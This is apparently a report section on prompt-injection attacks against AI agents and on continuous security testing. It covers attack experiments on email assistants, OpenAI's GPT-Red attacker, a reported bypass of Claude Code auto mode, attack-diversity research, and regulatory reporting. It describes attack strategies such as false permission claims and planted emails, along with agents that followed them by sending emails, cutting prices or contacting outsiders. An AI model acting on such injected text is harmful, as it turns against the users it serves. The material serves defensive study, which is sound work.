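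Suppose an agent has exactly the same information in two situations, one honest and one created by an attacker. Because it can't tell them apart, it acts on that information with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore wrongly acts in the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. Training can change p, but the two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

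The proof is correct, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say, it doesn't show that one exists in every product. The disagreement is therefore about the third step, and about how often an agent has no way to check.

#### The test on an email assistant

In a test of the argument, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had asked the assistant only for something like a summary, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking model made three separate series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each attempt. It could not use the usual wording of injections and had to make sending an email seem appropriate.

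The original emails had worked in one scenario (0.67%), while the revised ones worked in 96.7%, usually by making a false claim of permission look as though it came from the user. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models. Gemini 3 Pro fell for 92.6% of them and GPT-5.2 for 89.3%, while the newer GPT-5.4 fell for 63.3%.

This is strong evidence that a low rate on a static test can hide a serious weakness, but weaker evidence that the weakness is permanent. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt, which contained instructions to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The assistant also had no tool for checking claims. A real email program keeps a record of what its user has sent, so ordinary software could have exposed many of the false permissions.

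Attacks that relied on persuasion alone did less well. They rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't consider that figure reliable because the attacking model often broke its rules by claiming permission.

### Replies to the argument

An assistant can often verify facts outside the text, for example by looking up the refund in the company's records. A trustworthy answer lets it tell the two situations apart, so the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each method of checking covers only some. A company can check approvals and account numbers fairly easily, but it can't easily check whether a client is about to leave.

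Narrow tasks also allow strict rules. An assistant that only summarises email never needs to send any, so a rule against sending blocks no legitimate request. Another of their experiments supports this. An agent received a colleague's message that made one permitted request and one forbidden one, which was to write to an outsider. Without an explicit rule about outsiders, GPT-5.2 wrote to them in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The rule was only an instruction to the model, and software that enforced it could presumably have stopped the remaining 12% too. Such rules do limit what the agent can do without asking.

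Finally, a small remaining risk may be acceptable. The proof gives the errors within a pair of situations, but not how common each situation is. Let q be the share of indistinguishable requests that are attacks, L the loss from acting on an attack, and B the cost of refusing an honest request. Acting is better on average if qL < (1 − q)B. If one refund claim in 10,000 is false, an average false claim costs $200, and each wrongly refused claim costs $5 of staff time, then paying costs about two cents per claim and refusing costs about $5. At the same rate of fraud, the expected loss from paying a $1 million transfer would be $100, which would justify a phone call to check. This argument is weaker where attackers can send as many claims as they like, because they will send more once they learn that the agent pays, which raises q.

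### Whether the problem is nearly solved

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also called deterministic guarantees "challenging", and advised people to use its browser agent logged out where possible, check its confirmation requests and give it specific tasks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts considered the risk "a feature not a bug". On this view, the weakness comes with the ability to follow instructions in ordinary text.

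The results for Opus 5 prompted more optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's statement, but notes that this result requires auto mode. Opus 5 also did well against Gray Swan's separate attacks without additional safeguards, and even without auto mode, the attack success rate in the browser test was about an eighth of Opus 4.8's. If each generation improves this much, injection could become a risk that companies manage as banks manage card fraud.

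The two sides are partly answering different questions. OpenAI says that nobody can rule out every attack, which is compatible with attacks succeeding very rarely. Anthropic's stated aim is also less than complete protection. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, it called injection "far from a solved problem" and hoped for agents that could handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk".

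Five weeks after the Opus 5 system card appeared, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode in Claude Code 80% of the time. The attack was not on a browser agent, so it doesn't contradict the browser result, but it shows that a skilled person could still find an attack that beat the model and both layers together. "Nearly solved" is a fair description of how Opus 5 with auto mode handles the attacks in Anthropic's browser test, but it is too strong for agents in general.

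### Defences that raise another risk

Even a defence that reduces the risk it targets can increase another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy, and the researchers measured its effect on the other two. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45.

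Some side effects were hard to detect. After safety training meant to remove harmful knowledge, one version of Mistral, an open model, refused direct requests for private information as often as before, but an extraction attack recovered 60.1% more email addresses. In the smallest Llama model tested, similar training reduced compliance with direct requests by 31.4% but increased extraction by 13.0%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that this model's privacy had improved. Training a Llama 2 model with differential privacy also made it comply with 16.9% more harmful requests.

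These are relative changes, so a 60% increase could mean a rise from 5% to 8%. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves, increases and decreases were almost equally common (42 and 37), and the same defence could help one model and harm another. Most of the imbalance came from 14 models that other researchers had released, which had 41 increases and 8 decreases.

Further training of any kind may cause some of the harm. In four cases where a risk had risen, the researchers instead gave the original model a similar amount of training on mathematics problems. The risk fell in two cases and rose by less in the other two. Leaving certain parts of the network unchanged during defensive training offset at least 35% of the increase in five selected cases.

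All the models were open, with at most 13 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Meng and colleagues did not measure prompt injection, and they left out filters and other software around the model. The 77.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a product like Claude or ChatGPT, though side effects are possible there too.

Anthropic found a mild example in Opus 5, where some safeguards hand a conversation over to the older Opus 4.8. The system scored slightly worse on some measures of good behaviour with this switch, because the older model behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm. Willison reports that in a few runs of Rehberger's experiment, the agent tried to stop the harmful code it had started, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

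## What continuous security testing can show

Anthropic's perfect browser score and Rehberger's successful attack on Claude Code both concern Opus 5 with auto mode, and they became public about five weeks apart. A test result shows how one version of a system handled the attacks testers tried. Developers keep changing models and tools, and attackers keep learning, so a company that wants to know whether its agent is still safe has to keep testing it with new attacks.

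### The testing cycle

Testers attack the system, record what worked, repair the weakness and repeat the attack to check the repair. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes this cycle for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. New attacks come from Google's own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers whom Google pays for reporting flaws, and published reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it and assign it to a team. A program then generates variants of the attack. Google trains its defences on some of these variants and keeps others for testing.

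Google makes urgent repairs by changing rules in ordinary software, such as one that removes suspicious web addresses, because this is faster than retraining a classifier or Gemini itself. To test a new defence, Google simulates attacks on the finished products with the defence on and off. This comparison isolates the effect of the repair, which a single success rate can't do. But the test attacks are variants of ones Google already knows, so the comparison is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Gavish gives no success rates.

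In December 2025 OpenAI updated its browser agent after an automated attacker found a new class of injections. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the model against these attacks and strengthened the software around it. It can also imitate attacks it observes in real use and put them through the same process.

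A retest has to cover more than the repaired weakness. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic, which trained Claude to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A retest using only tool results would have shown an improvement.

Testers also need to run new tests after changes outside the model, such as the rapid changes in connectors that PromptArmor recorded. If the accounts office connected its assistant to another shared folder, the model and its tools would stay the same, but a successful attacker could steal more.

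### What each method can find

| Method | What it is best at finding | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Known attacks that work better on a new version than on the last | Attacks written later, or for this particular system |
| Human competition | Unexpected ideas from many people | Anything outside the organisers' scenarios |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the real product, including ordinary software faults | How often attacks succeed |
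| Automated attacker | Large numbers of attacks, including long ones | Kinds of attack that its training did not encourage |
| Monitoring of live use | What criminals actually try | Attacks that leave no trace, and misuse of other companies' models |

Adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that did well on fixed benchmarks, but these benchmarks are still useful for catching mistakes. Every version is tested against the same attacks, so a sudden rise in failures is a clear warning. A human competition produces fresher attacks, but Gray Swan's took hundreds of people three weeks, and a developer can't easily organise that before every release.

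A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, can uncover problems that a test of the model would miss. The Claude for Chrome flaw, for example, was in the software that accepted a fake click, not in the model. But a bounty doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. If reports fall from ten a month to two, the product may have become safer, or the researchers may have moved on.

Of these methods, only monitoring shows what real attackers do. It could help estimate how many incoming messages contain injections. It also requires the company to examine what its users and their agents are doing, which itself reduces users' privacy.

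Automated attackers are easier to rerun whenever something changes. OpenAI says its browser attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from both its human testing and outside reports. Most companies that deploy agents can't copy this, because they lack the computing power and can't see the model's private reasoning. In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, only about a third said their organisation had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse.

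Developers can also bring in outside testers. OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced its strongest automated attacker, GPT-Red, on 15 July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe its training, which started from GPT-5.5. In a typical training exercise, a defending model worked on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code. GPT-Red could alter one thing the defender would read, such as a tool result or a small set of files. It could try drafts on the defender and study the results before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks rejected attacks that changed something a real outsider couldn't reach.

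GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and each defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Attacker and defenders trained at the same time, a method called self-play, so GPT-Red had to find better attacks as the defenders improved. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run.

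To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI had it attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the public competition. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Some of this advantage came from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human rate when it had to write a single attack without practice. It did much better when it could test its drafts first, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

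GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. One class of direct attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 now succeeded less than 10% of the time. When GPT-Red attacked successive models in the copied competition, its success rate fell with each release, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model was simply refusing more requests.

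GPT-5.6 did worse on material it had not met in training. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some whole datasets and the entire field of coding agents out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 failed to resist between 11% and just under 50% of attacks, compared with the 0.05% failure rate on direct injections that OpenAI publicised. Marking errors and ambiguous cases explain some of the failures, but the higher figures are more relevant to someone worried about an unfamiliar attack. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the competition, but nobody had adapted those attacks to it.

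Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that develop over several turns. Since it normally altered one place at a time, it probably also had little training on attacks split across several emails. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers, layered safeguards and live monitoring. The company doesn't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it too.

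### Large collections of similar attacks

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a safer agent. They ran two published automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

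The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in this training. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful method hijacked it in 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model imitates correct answers. They also built a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, designed to find more varied attacks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked.

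| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* for Help Net Security, reported that the bigger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack in three of four tests. This is accurate, but two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and both are on Llama, where the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The claim that more attacks made an agent worse therefore depends mainly on the first row, and even a difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance. The agents were easier to hijack than agents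 trained on fewer attacks, but not easier than untrained ones. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random set of tasks.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Damianakis and Psounis cite the 2026 paper on reasoning-enabled task alignment, discussed in the section on training, in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training. These attacks clustered around two templates. After this training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

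He and colleagues think PISmith and RL-Hammer had found a few strategies and kept rewording them. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can satisfy the measure with superficial changes. To measure variety in strategy, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked and grouped the descriptions. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training.

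PIPETTE-Red receives an extra reward of s(1 − e), where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is a language model's score for how well existing strategies explain the attack. Repeating an old strategy therefore earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE-Red's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60, and agents trained on its attacks did best in all four comparisons. Its collection of 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B was also the largest, so size does no harm if the attacks are varied enough. He and colleagues haven't shown that variety alone caused the improvement, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

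A security test needs to cover every kind of attack because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis define a system's robustness as the share of scenarios in which it survives the kind of attack that succeeds against it most often. A test that leaves out that kind will overstate the system's robustness, however many attacks of other kinds it includes.

In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. *ASPIRE*, a 2026 study, compared two ways of searching for attacks. A search that concentrated on what already worked had a higher success rate than one that looked for new methods (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found far fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against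 81). A developer who looked only at success rates would therefore have chosen the search that found fewer vulnerabilities.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that a large benchmark can cover a narrower range of attacks than a smaller one. Even a set of benchmarks that tests every attack property separately may never test two of them in the same attack.

### No successes in 129 trials

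The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 may have solved browser injection because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. How low a success rate this implies is a standard problem in statistics. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

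p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 129 trials, the limit is about 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of the same size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time.

If the true rate were 2.3%, an attacker who tried 100 new scenarios of the same kind would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to lower the limit to 0.1%.

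The 2.3% limit applies to scenarios, each of which allowed ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would give a limit of about 0.23%, but attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. Results from similar scenarios aren't independent either. If the 129 scenarios contained only 20 distinct attacks and the rest behaved like copies, the limit would be about 14%.

More seriously, the rule holds only if future attacks resemble a random sample of the attacks tested, and an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the testers missed. Suppose that 1% of the attacks testers might write are of a kind that always succeeds. A random sample of 129 would contain none of them about 27% of the time (0.99¹²⁹), and the test would then report no successes. An attacker who discovered that kind could succeed every time. If the testers would never think of it, no number of trials would reveal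 it.

For this reason, the 2.3% isn't an upper limit on what someone like Rehberger can achieve. A better test would have skilled people study the particular system and report how much time, access and computing power they had. The result would still depend on who took part, but readers would at least know how much effort had failed.

### Harm outside the conversation

An injection test usually has a clear result, because software can check whether the agent sent the file. In privacy and fraud, the harm often comes later and affects someone outside the conversation. A tester can check whether a reply mentions a colleague's operation, but not what the supplier who reads it will do with the information. If a model helps identify someone from their posts, the transcript could look the same whether the user is a recruiter or a stalker.

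Fraud committed with a model is even harder to test this way. The victim may pay weeks later, through a bank that the AI company has no connection with. Testers can count refusals or pay volunteers to read the model's messages, but neither measures how much money the model helped to steal.

In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, the attacker's score depended on how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. A friendly message for a romance scammer to send would presumably score almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues also rejected attacks that already contained forbidden material and asked only for a simple change, such as a translation. That makes sense for weapons, since translating a recipe adds little to it. But translation was one of the main uses of ChatGPT that workers in the scam compounds described, and scammers need it when they can't write the victim's language.

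Fraud against agents is easier to test, because a researcher can build a fake shop and see whether the agent pays. But a test that ends with the session would miss a false memory that leads to a bad payment three weeks later. To measure the harm from fraud committed with models, AI companies would have to link their records with those of banks, messaging services and victims. The Cambodian case began this way, when WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead. Sharing records on a larger scale would also put innocent people's privacy at risk by disclosing their conversations and payments.

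### Legal duties and published results

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests, to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify how many attempts testers must make, which attacks they must try or how often attacks may succeed.

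A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety and security measures with what companies were already doing. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example of a company framework modelled on the code, which includes qualified and properly resourced testing teams, monitoring after release, independent assessors and updates to each model's report. These measures are much closer to a continuous cycle than what the Act's wording describes.

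The duty may still leave out most of the abuses discussed here. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over AI, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, but one stolen inbox or an ordinary romance scam would not obviously count. Article 55 applies to the model's developer, so a firm that builds an email assistant on someone else's model normally has no duty under it to test the assistant.

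The code also does not guarantee that outsiders will see the results. Signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office and must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Most public information therefore depends on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that its system card for Opus 4.6 separated results by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a single section on prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, it covered only known attacks through connectors and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. The later card for GPT-6 Astra was more informative and included results from both GPT-Red and Gray Swan.

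Google has also become more open. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the safety report it had promised governments. Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes the figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash given above, with the number of attempts, and singles out one technique.

Detailed reporting can make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic published a 78.6% attack success rate after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, and a company that never ran such a test has no comparable number to explain. Common rules on what to report would reduce this disadvantage. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that testers report each technique they tried and its results, along with the overall success rate. Readers could then judge whether a low rate came from broad testing or from many versions of a few attacks.
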